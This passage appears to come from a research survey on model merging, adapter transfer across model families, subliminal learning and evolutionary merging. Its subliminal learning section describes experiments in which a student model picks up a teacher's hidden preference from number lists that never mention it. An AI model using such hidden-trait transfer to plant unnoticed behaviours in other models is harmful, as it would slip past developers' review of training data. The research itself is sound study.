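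The comparison is limited because the barrier that alignment removed was small to begin with. Gilestro validated the aligner only by checking that it could match a network to a reordered and rescaled copy of itself, so the aligner might have missed a better alignment of the conflicting networks. Still, some of the damage was unavoidable. If the parents contradict each other on a share c of all inputs, the child can agree with at most one parent on each of those inputs, so the average of its error rates against the two parents is at least c/2.

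Averaging did more damage than this minimum. As the share of conflicting classes rose, the merged classifier's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03, whereas copying one parent would have satisfied that parent's labels. Language models showed the same pattern. Gilestro trained pairs of adapters to follow opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", which does not state a direction. At full conflict, each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on the disputed function, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs.

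By contrast, two classifiers could still be merged when their separate training involved no contradiction. Each learned classes that the other lacked, and the two received their inputs in different formats. Even after they had trained apart for 6.4 times as long as the original training, no barrier remained after alignment. Each had forgotten the other's classes and scored only about 0.50 alone, but the averaged model scored 0.955 at every stage.

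In these experiments, separation alone did not cause reproductive isolation, but the models were small classifiers with only ten possible answers. Other researchers have found that longer training harms merges between larger models.

### The effects of longer training

Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned image and language models for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged seven or eight specialists trained for the same number of steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the T5-Base language specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks, but task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all produced worse merged models from the specialists trained longer. Plain averaging did not get worse with longer training, although it gave poor results throughout.

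When the same study used adapters instead of whole models, every merging method performed worse after long training. TIES lost 9.9 percentage points on the language tasks and more than 16 on the image tasks.

Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to difficult examples, which often have unusual features or wrong labels. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. The researchers measured memorisation by comparing a model's confidence in the right answer to an example with and without that example in its training data. For the hardest examples, the difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for easy examples it never exceeded 0.01.

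Merging mostly destroyed this late learning. More than half of the examples that a specialist had classified correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. The weight changes from different specialists also interfered with one another more as training continued. Removing the hardest examples from training made the merged models worse, but stopping training early improved them. On the language tasks, merging with TIES scored 77.0% when the specialists had trained for an average of 269 steps, compared with 72.2% after 2,048 steps.

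Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found a different pattern in adapters for Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained each specialist for five times as long as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data. Averaging worked best with specialists that had not yet reached their lowest loss, while TIES worked best with those trained well past it.

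The table compares the effects of long training in the two studies. Horoi and colleagues' figures are for T5-Base, and the Qwen figures are averages over mathematics, coding, instruction following and multilingual questions.

| Study and type of training | Parents per merge | Plain averaging | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horoi and colleagues, whole models | 7 | No loss | Lost 4.5 points |
| Horoi and colleagues, adapters | 7 | Lost 2 to 3 points | Lost 9.9 points |
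| Kozodoi and colleagues, adapters | 5 | Lost 14 to 23 points | Peaked 2.5 to 8.7 points above its score at the optimum |

The merging method matters in both studies, but it cannot explain why they disagree, since TIES merges got worse in one and better in the other. Kozodoi and colleagues point to differences in how the specialists were made. They used larger models, a constant learning rate, and adapters with a rank of 16, twice that of Horoi and colleagues' main experiments. An adapter's rank sets how much it can change the base model, and Horoi and colleagues found that a higher rank reduces the damage.

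Gilestro merged pairs of language-model adapters trained on unrelated tasks. The merged score rose from 0.76 to 0.95 when the adapters trained for twelve passes through the data instead of one. These adapters also had a rank of 16, so rank alone cannot explain why their merges improved while Kozodoi and colleagues' averages got worse.

The tasks and the number of parents may explain more. A program generated Gilestro's tasks and checked the answers, so the training data probably contained few of the odd or mislabelled examples that Horoi and colleagues blame. These merges also had only two parents, so averaging diluted each parent's changes less than in merges of five or seven. Testing this would require varying the number of parents and the share of difficult examples separately.

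Long training makes models harder to merge but does not fully isolate them. In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, the average loss barrier between specialists grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the optimum. The merged models lost accuracy, sometimes a lot, but most still worked.

### Tasks that merge badly

Some tasks lose much more performance than others in the same merge. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight base models into specialists on eight language tasks, then merged the specialists with five methods. They also merged 25 groups of eight existing adapters for Mistral-7B. In two-thirds of those groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its specialist's score. Only one group kept the loss on every task within 10%.

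Merging Qwen2.5-14B specialists by plain averaging lowered accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but it lowered accuracy on WNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 12.7%. The other merging methods did no better than 19.7% on WNLI.

In a statistical test, the task had a very strong effect on performance loss (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). Cao and colleagues conclude that incompatible tasks, rather than flawed methods, are the main cause of collapse. This is somewhat overstated, because on Llama3.1-8B, merges using DARE lost an average of 66% of the specialists' performance, compared with 22% for plain averaging.

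WNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scores 12.7% must usually give the opposite answer or an invalid one. In the standard release of these tasks, the code 1 means "follows" in WNLI but "does not follow" in RTE, a similar task in the same merge. If the specialists answered with these codes, the low score may come from Gilestro's conflicting conventions rather than from incompatible skills.

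Cao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model represents each input internally as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. If two parent models place the same input a distance Δ apart, their merged child must place it at least Δ/2 from one of them, whatever the merging method. However, a child whose internal representations differ from its parents' could still answer correctly.

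### Predicting a failed merge

If contradiction ruins a merge, developers should be able to detect it in the parents beforehand. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of adapters, made under 13 training conditions with three runs each. Some pairs learned contradictory conventions for the same prompts, some learned the same conventions for the same prompts, and others trained for longer on unrelated tasks. For each pair, Gilestro calculated the merge penalty, the accuracy that the merged model loses compared with giving each task to the parent trained on it.

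Before each merge, both parents answered the same questions. The larger the share on which they disagreed, the larger the merge penalty tended to be (rank correlation ρ = 0.45, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match in ranking). When Gilestro held out each training condition in turn and predicted its merge penalties from the other conditions, the correlation was still about 0.35 to 0.40. Counting only confident disagreements, which should exclude cases where one parent was guessing, barely changed the result.

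The cosine similarity between the parents' weight changes reflected their shared training data. At first it seemed to be a better predictor of the penalty, with a correlation of 0.60 in an initial set of pairs. But in that set, the pairs with conflicting conventions were also the ones that shared training prompts, which make weight changes more alike. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts but had no conflicting conventions, the correlation fell to 0.03.

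Model kinship, a related measure from Hu and colleagues, may therefore help identify parents with different skills without showing whether those skills will combine safely. Two parents can have similar weight changes because they learned the same thing or opposite answers to the same questions.

Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by merging all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. None of four measures based on weights, including cosine similarity, correlated significantly with the loss. The distance between the parents' internal representations did, for every merging method except DARE. They measured this in the last layer, which feeds directly into the model's answer, so the distance is probably closely related to disagreement.

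Their measure also helped to choose better adapters to merge. In one group of eight adapters, the worst-affected task lost 70.8% of its score. When the researchers replaced that task's adapter with a more compatible one, the group's worst loss fell to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another.

These tests are useful for screening, but a correlation of 0.45 means that many pairs merge better or worse than their disagreement suggests. Gilestro's sample was also too small to establish that disagreement is a better predictor than each of the alternatives. And the test questions have to cover the area where the parents conflict. Two parents might give the same answer to every mathematics question and still format dates differently.

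### Incompatible genes and incompatible models

Biologists attribute many failed hybrids to Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities. Suppose an ancestral population has alleles a and b at two loci. After the population splits, one lineage replaces a with A, and the other replaces b with B. Each new allele works well in its own lineage, but A and B have never occurred together. If they interact badly, a hybrid that inherits both may be sterile or die.

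The risk of incompatibility grows faster as lineages diverge. With k genetic changes between them, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might be incompatible, so 10 changes give 45 pairs and 20 changes give 190. In Gilestro's simulation of this process, hybrids were as fit as their parents at first, then became less fit than the common ancestor.

Gilestro's trained networks match this theory only loosely. Their conflicts were between two answers to the same question, which Gilestro treats as rival alleles at one locus, whereas the biological incompatibilities are between different loci. The conflicts also arose because the experimenter deliberately taught contradictory answers. In the biological case, neither lineage acquires anything harmful on its own, and no gene in one has to contradict its counterpart in the other. In the test closest to the biological case, classifiers were trained separately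 without conflict, and no incompatibility emerged.

Horoi and colleagues' overtrained specialists are in some ways a better match. Late in training, each specialist acquires weight changes that improve its own performance but interfere with the other specialists' changes after a merge. However, the resulting decline in the merged model's performance is gradual, and the study does not show that the number of incompatibilities grows with the square of the number of changes.

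A sterile hybrid cannot reproduce at all, but a merged model may fail on the disputed questions and still handle others well. Developers could also retrain one parent to follow the other's convention before merging, a remedy unavailable to separate species.

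## Can adapters carry a trait from one model to another, or from one family to another?

Developers can move a single skill between models without merging the whole networks. They train the skill into an adapter on one model, then attach the adapter to another model whose weight matrices have the right shapes. How well the skill works there depends largely on how closely the second model is related to the first.

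### How an adapter works

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer in a language model multiplies its input x by matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each such matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output changes from Wx to

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the 4,096 input numbers into 16, and B expands those into 4,096 corrections, one for each output number. Together, A and B have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. The low rank that makes the adapter small also limits what it can do, because the 4,096 corrections for any input must together form a mixture of the same 16 patterns, the columns of B.

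B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. After training, a developer can keep A and B in a separate file or add BA to W permanently. Adding BA produces an ordinary fine-tuned model whose task vector is BA. (Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, omitted here.) The separate file is small. *Heirloom*, a 2026 paper on personalising the models that run on phones, describes a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B that takes up 35 megabytes and has 17.4 million weights, compared with 1.7 billion in the base model.

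An adapter can work as well as full fine-tuning on its original base model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two on 17 tasks, using three models that had only been pretrained. The unmodified models scored 0.592 on average, the fully fine-tuned ones 0.707, and those with rank-8 adapters 0.743. Attaching the same adapter to another copy of the same base produces the same model, so the trait is not diluted as it is when models are averaged.

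### Moving an adapter to a relative of its base

An adapter's correction, BAx, depends on the input x, which comes from the model the adapter is attached to. If further training changes how that model represents information, the same A and B produce different corrections. For example, an adapter with A = (1, 0) uses only the first of two input numbers, so it can't respond to relevant information that the recipient model represents in the second.

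*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B still works after the base model is trained further. The researchers trained an adapter for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, then trained the base on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After each stage they attached the old adapter to the updated base. It always worked less well than on the original base, but every updated model scored higher with it than without it. The adapter worked best on the last of the four updated models, which had received the most further training, so the kind of training seems to matter as well as the amount.

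The same researchers found that an adapter can retain a skill even when it scores poorly at normal strength. They trained Llama further on a set of instructions and combined this update with old adapters. At full strength, the combination scored 35.6% at sorting newsgroup posts by topic and 52.4% on MMLU. When they multiplied the update by 0.6 and the adapter by 1.9, the newsgroup score rose to 77.2%. Similar changes raised the MMLU score to 73.4%. They searched for the multipliers that scored best, which inflates the results, and shrinking the update presumably loses some of what the base model learned from it.

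Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, corrected the adapter instead. They moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which handles only text, to its sibling Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also handles images. They ran the same text through both models and recorded the inputs to the matching layers, X_S in the source and X_T in the target. Using a form of least squares, they found a matrix T that satisfies

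X_T T ≈ X_S,

and built it into the adapter by replacing A with AT^⊤. In the example with two input numbers, T would swap them, and A would become (0, 1).

After training on ten new text tasks, the moved adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from random weights. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.1 to 2.2 points. In one set of runs, adapters moved without T reached 83.0% and those moved with T reached 83.7%, so perhaps half of the benefit came from the correction. On five image tasks, where the old adapters already came from the same base, reuse raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.3%.

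These gains measure the benefit of starting training from a moved adapter, not how well the adapter works before further training. Starting this way sometimes reduced accuracy. One adapter raised accuracy by 1.45 points when the task was to label tweets as positive or negative, but lowered it by 0.95 points when the task was to answer yes or no to a proposed label for tweets from the same collection.

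### Combining several adapters

A developer who wants several skills at once can average the adapters, but has to average the products BA. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives a different result. Suppose one adapter adds the first input number to the first output, and another adds the second input number to the second output:

Adapter 1: A₁ = (1, 0), B₁ = (1, 0), which adds (x₁, 0)

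Adapter 2: A₂ = (0, 1), B₂ = (0, 1), which adds (0, x₂)

Each B is a column, written here as a row. Averaging the products adds (0.5x₁, 0.5x₂), which leaves both skills at half strength. Averaging the factors gives A = (0.5, 0.5) and B = (0.5, 0.5), which adds 0.25(x₁ + x₂) to each output. This leaves each skill at a quarter strength, and each input also affects the wrong output.

The general formula appears in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). If adapter 1 has share λ, averaging the factors gives

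λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last term pairs one adapter's A with the other's B, although the two were not trained together. Averaging the factors can also destroy a trait that both adapters share. If two adapters' factors differ only in sign, the adapters have the same effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA, but averaging their factors gives zero. Reordered hidden units cause a similar problem.

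The first runs in *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on individual documents, accidentally weighted both the A and B matrices by 1/N. With eight adapters, each one's own update then had 1/64 of its original strength instead of 1/8. One remedy, used in *Open Vision Banana* (2026), is to stack the A matrices on top of each other and place the weighted B matrices side by side. This reproduces the weighted sum of the products exactly, but the combined adapter is larger because n adapters of rank 64 become one of rank 64n.

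Even a correct average dilutes each adapter. Some traits survive this because a classifier only needs the right answer to score higher than the wrong ones. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, worked out the effect for a simple linear classifier. Its margin is the gap between the score of the right label and that of the best wrong label, divided by the overall size of the weights. If the base and T adapters each have margin γ on their own tasks, the best possible merge has a margin of

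γ / √(T + 1)

on every task. With eight adapters, the margin falls to a third of its original size, but it stays positive and the answers stay right. The proof assumes that inputs from different tasks have nothing in common, which is rarely true in practice.

The same team tested the merging rule that follows from this theory, called MaLoRA, on three image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. Each benchmark covers several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. On average, MaLoRA kept 93.3% of the accuracy of separately tuned adapters, and five other methods kept between 92.9% and 93.2%. Every method kept at least 97% on the three language benchmarks, but only 64% to 66% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The choice of method mattered much less than the benchmark, as in Cao and colleagues' merges of whole models.

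Averaging adapters seems to damage new knowledge more than general skill. In *Mostly Reading*, an average of four or more document adapters kept 93% to 99% of the specialists' scores on open-book questions, but little of their advantage over the base model on fill-in-the-blank questions. The likely reason, as the title suggests, is that open-book scores mostly measure reading, which the base model can already do. Gilestro's comparison of routing and averaging found the same pattern, with little lost on tasks the base model could handle by itself.

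### Projecting an adapter into another family

The obstacles are greater when the recipient comes from a different family. *Heirloom* describes a phone maker replacing its base model. The new base has fewer layers, and three of every four use a different attention mechanism. Its vocabulary is larger and numbers the tokens differently. The old adapter's matrices no longer have matching places to attach.

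Projection methods try to translate an adapter using only the weights of the two models. They rely on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as

W = UΣV^⊤.

The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are directions in the output, and Σ lists how strongly W connects each pair, from strongest to weakest. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, use the decomposition in three steps:

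1. Decompose the corresponding matrices of the source and target models, and keep the strongest directions of each.
2. Find the linear map that best carries the source's directions onto the target's.
3. Use the aligned directions to project the adapter's update into the target model.

The procedure needs no training or data and takes less than 20 minutes on a modest graphics card. Its weak point is the second step, which matches directions by strength, because the fifth-strongest direction in Llama may not have the same function as the fifth-strongest in Qwen. The printed formula for the third step is also incomplete, because its matrices can be multiplied only if the two models' weight matrices have the same shape.

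Xia and colleagues tested transfers between Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using four sets of questions about science and common sense. They measured each target model's accuracy without an adapter, with an adapter trained directly on it, and with a transferred adapter. The table shows the five cases in which direct training raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

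| Target and test | No adapter | Trained adapter | Transferred adapter | Share of trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Challenge | 71.44 | 73.55 | 75.20 | 178% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 68.38 | 70.82 | 70.65 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 73.38 | 74.57 | 73.72 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HellaSwag | 49.80 | 51.80 | 49.95 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 56.57 | 60.92 | 56.67 | 2% |

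Direct training helped most on HellaSwag with Llama, but almost none of that gain transferred. The strongest transfer results are on ARC-Challenge, which has only about a thousand test questions. A score on a test that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so gains of two or three points are weak evidence.

Xia and colleagues report an average relative gain of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for trained ones, and describe the two as close. The sixteen results in their table average 0.67% and 1.32%, so transfer kept about half of the gain from training. Two ARC-Challenge results account for four-fifths of the total gain from transfer. On an easier set of science questions, an adapter whose matrices were only resized to fit Llama scored 83.20%, almost the same as the 83.31% from projection. The directly trained adapter scored 82.29%, below the unmodified model's 82.60%.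 At least on that test, the improvement may have little to do with what the adapter had learned.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, obtained better results with image generators. Their method, ProLoRA, builds on *LoRA-X* (2025), which makes adapters easier to move by restricting them during training to directions the base model already uses. ProLoRA works with ordinary adapters. It splits an adapter's update into a part within the source matrix's directions and a part outside them, then projects each part into the corresponding space of the target. It transfers updates only between layers whose directions are similar enough.

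One test used adapters that teach an image generator to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog. Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved them from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B and scored how closely the new pictures resembled the subject. SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with one trained on it directly. An adapter transferred by projection scored 0.501, or 80% of the gain from direct training, but one copied without projection scored 0.475, or 66% of the gain. SSD-1B is a smaller model derived from Stable Diffusion XL, so the test is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated families.

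A projection can look accurate without preserving the trait. *DART* (2026), a paper on reusing adapters in video generators, notes that an adapter can keep its rank and the overall strength of its update while its effect changes. Transfers therefore have to be judged by the recipient's behaviour. Another approach is to design the adapter around something models share. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) trains adapters on patterns of attention between words, which it finds are similar across language models, so one adapter can work with several of them.

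The transfer tests described here did not measure a safety trait. Cross-LoRA's tests cover science and common sense, ProLoRA's cover pictures, and GRAFT's text tasks mostly involve classifying reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. One MaLoRA benchmark tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments, not how the model itself behaves, and MaLoRA's adapters stay on their original base model. A habit of refusing harmful requests might transfer better or worse than the ability to answer science questions.

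### Training on another model's output

A trait can also reach another family without any exchange of weights, if developers train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). This avoids the problem of incompatible matrices because every language model can process text. Trans-LoRA uses this method to replace an adapter. The old model generates examples with its adapter attached, and developers train a new adapter on them for the new base model. According to Xia and colleagues, this works across families but takes about as long as training the original adapter.

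Ordinarily, the developer can see what such a text teaches. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception that they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait that its training data does not mention. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
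3. They fine-tune a student, made from the same base model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare how often it answers "owl" before and after training.

The student often acquires the teacher's preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which students trained on about 26,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter answered "cat" 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

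Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose a teacher differs from the base by a small task vector τ, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about Jτ. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs, its weights change by

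ηJ^⊤Jτ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

τ · (ηJ^⊤Jτ) = η|Jτ|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. A student from another base has a different matrix in place of J, and the guarantee disappears. The calculation applies most directly to teachers whose weights have changed, so it only partly explains experiments in which the preference comes from an instruction.

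### How far subliminal learning reaches

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest in adapters of intermediate rank and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the wording around the question. One Qwen student was trained on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, and each list followed an opening line that named the model as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included that line, but in only 12.9% when it didn't. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

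Feng and colleagues trace the result about rank to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Adapters of different ranks need different learning rates, and when the team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. High-rank adapters also acquired the preference when large weights were penalised, and fully fine-tuned models did when trained on far more lists. Adapters therefore strengthen subliminal learning but do not cause it. Feng and colleagues suggest that any constraint favouring simple solutions strengthens it, since a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than thousands of separate adjustments.

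A shared starting model is less essential than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small teacher and student models with different degrees of relatedness. They compared each student with control students taught by an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much their probability of naming it typically rose.

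| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two separate families | 14% | 2.5 points |

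The teacher and student share a base model only in the first row. The next three rows pair Pythia models that were pretrained separately, and the last row pairs Pythia with another family. The transfers in all five rows are statistically significant, so subliminal learning can cross between families, but it becomes much rarer and weaker. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so the average effect across all students is smaller still. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

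Some of the signal may be simple enough for unrelated models to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia students from the same base, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The rest of the signal must therefore lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

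Transfer between separately trained models was more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word rather than from finished text. In this setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the trait is not fully hidden, because the training data includes the teacher's slightly higher probability for "bear". When Tang's team removed animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

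Useful skills follow a similar pattern. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. Students then trained on its answers to ordinary questions. A student from the same base model became better at counting letters than its control, which stayed at 26.6%, but was still far worse than the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

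Some transfer may be possible between closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The paper extracted the internal change that a trait caused in one version, then tested whether adding that change to the same version or the other made the trait-influenced number lists more predictable. It did in both cases, but the effect was smaller in the other version. Adding the change to a model from a different family did not have this effect.

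Training on text that openly demonstrates a trait is a more dependable way to pass it to an unrelated family than hidden signals or a projected adapter. But training takes more compute than copying a file, and the student learns the trait anew instead of inheriting the weights that produce it.

### Adapters and plasmids

Bacteria often pass genes to one another on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A plasmid might hold a few genes for resisting an antibiotic. Adapters and plasmids are both small compared with the host's weights or genome, and both add a trait while leaving the original intact. A bacterium that loses a plasmid loses the traits the plasmid gave it, and removing an adapter restores the base model exactly. Some plasmids also insert themselves into the chromosome, much as a developer can permanently add an adapter's update, BA, to the base weights,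 W.

Adapters resemble genes least in transfers between distant relatives. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, so a gene for an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic can specify the same enzyme in a distantly related species. The gene may still fail there, for example because the new host doesn't switch it on. Adapters have no comparable shared code. An adapter's weights are corrections to one model's internal numbers, and separately trained models arrange those numbers differently. Text is closer to the genetic code than weights are in this respect, because models from any family can learn from it.

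Plasmids also copy themselves. Each has a site where the cell's machinery starts to duplicate it, and many carry genes for building the bridge to another cell. A plasmid can therefore spread through a population even if it slightly harms its hosts, as long as it reaches new cells faster than its hosts lose it or die out. An adapter file has no equivalent features, so it spreads only if a person, or software a person has set up, copies it and attaches it to another model. A harmful adapter can still become common, but only if people find it useful or fail to notice the harm.

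GRAFT automates part of that choice. Dinh and colleagues began with a library of 28 text adapters and 22 image adapters. For each new task, a program compares the task's description with short adapter descriptions, which Claude Opus 5 wrote from the adapters' public web pages. It picks the closest match, trains a copy on the task and adds the result to the library, where later tasks can use it. Adapters chosen more often therefore leave more descendants, although each still needs a developer's system to copy and train it. The program does not test the candidates before choosing, so an adapter with a well-matched description can be chosen over one that works better.

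## What happens when merging is guided by selection?

Evolutionary merging, unlike GRAFT, tests its candidates. It builds many merged models, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. This can find merges a person would be unlikely to guess, but the outcome depends heavily on what the score measures.

### One generation of an evolutionary merge

The best-known demonstration came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, set out to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Their three parents all descended from Mistral-7B. One specialised in Japanese and two in mathematics, mostly in English. Each generation of the search has four steps:

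1. Propose several recipes. A recipe has six numbers, two for each parent: its weight in the merge, and its density, the share of its weight changes that DARE and TIES keep. The first recipes are random draws centred on 0.5.
2. Build a child from each recipe. With six numbers to set, the standard formula calls for 4 + ⌊3 ln 6⌋ = 9 children.
3. Score every child on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese.
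4. Shift the random draws towards the recipes that scored best, and repeat.

The search algorithm, CMA-ES, stopped after 1,000 children, or about 111 generations, and the researchers kept the child with the highest score. Only the recipes evolved, so even the thousandth child came directly from the three original models.

The table gives scores on a separate test of 250 problems. The last two rows involve a second kind of search, described below.

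| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 |
| DARE with TIES, default settings | 35.2 |
| Best of six models fine-tuned on the search's 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved recipe | 52.0 |
| Evolved path through the layers | 36.4 |
| Evolved recipe, then evolved path | 55.2 |

In 2024 this was a strong result for a model with seven billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 50.4% on the same test, and GPT-4 scored 78.8%. Merging with default settings beat the best parent by about 5 points, and selecting the settings added almost 17 more, so most of the improvement came from selection. However, the scoring rule exaggerates the gain in mathematical ability. An answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so a parent that solved a problem but explained it in English got no credit.

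In the winning recipe, the parents' weights added up to nearly 2, so the merge was closer to adding task vectors than to averaging them. The Japanese parent had the highest density. It descends from a version of Mistral-7B that was further pretrained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which changed the model's weights a lot. DARE works badly on changes that large, so dropping fewer of them was a good choice.

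The choice of parents still mattered. In a separate test, the search reached 50.0% with only relevant parents and 40.8% after the researchers added eight irrelevant ones. Traits that the search didn't score could also get worse. The evolved model averaged 70.5 on general Japanese tests, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese parent, but its score on one of them, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 72.1 to 65.7. A search that scores only mathematics could weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests in the same way.

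Gilestro also found that testing several children works better than relying on one recipe. On hard tasks, the child that scored best on held-out questions outperformed a fixed blend in every training run, including one in which the fixed blend failed badly and the selected child did not.

### Evolving the path through the layers

Akiba and colleagues' second search changes which layers an input passes through, without changing the weights inside each layer. It lines up the 64 layers of two models three times, making 192 slots, and switches each slot on or off, which allows 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, paths.

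A layer can malfunction when its input comes from a layer that did not precede it in training, so the search also sets a multiplier for each connection between layers. Without these multipliers, the evolved model's performance fell by more than 20%. The best path ran through nearly all the layers of the first model before alternating between the two models.

Used alone, this search improved on the best parent by about six points. Applied to the Japanese parent and the model made with the evolved recipe, it raised the score from 52.0% to 55.2%. That gain is eight questions out of 250, which could be chance, and the new model was also larger, with ten billion weights.

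This kind of merge keeps each layer whole, so it does not dilute weight changes. In principle, the parents do not need a common base model, so it could combine models from different families. The mathematics experiment did not test this, since all its parents came from Mistral-7B.

### Cheaper scoring

Testing a child model takes much longer than building it by merging. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that Akiba and colleagues' search would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. Their own method reduces the computation needed for scoring about fifty-fold by testing each child on a random sample of as little as 2% of the questions and predicting its answers to the rest.

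The predictions come from item response theory, a statistical method for designing and scoring exams. It gives a model with ability γ a probability of answering a question correctly of

1 / (1 + exp(−αγ + β)),

where β is the question's difficulty and α is how strongly the question depends on that ability. Suppose α = 1 and β = 1. A parent with ability 2 then has a 73% chance of a correct answer, and a parent with ability 0 has a 27% chance. Mencattini and colleagues assume that a child's ability is a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. A child with half of each parent's ability has an ability of 1 and a 50% chance.

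The method estimates the two shares from the child's answers to the sample. It then adds the number of sampled questions the child got right to the number it is expected to get right among the rest.

This assumption is blending inheritance again, applied to abilities instead of weights. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference between parents can violate it, but argue that it holds well enough for the successful merges that a search is meant to find. But the score also has to identify failed merges. Estimating the shares from each child's own answers should help, because a child that fails most of the sample will get low shares of both parents' abilities.

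Child models evolved this way did about as well on Japanese mathematics as those evolved with the full set of questions. Using the method to merge a mathematics model with models for other languages gave 10% to 20% higher accuracy than standard merging methods.

### Populations in which children become parents

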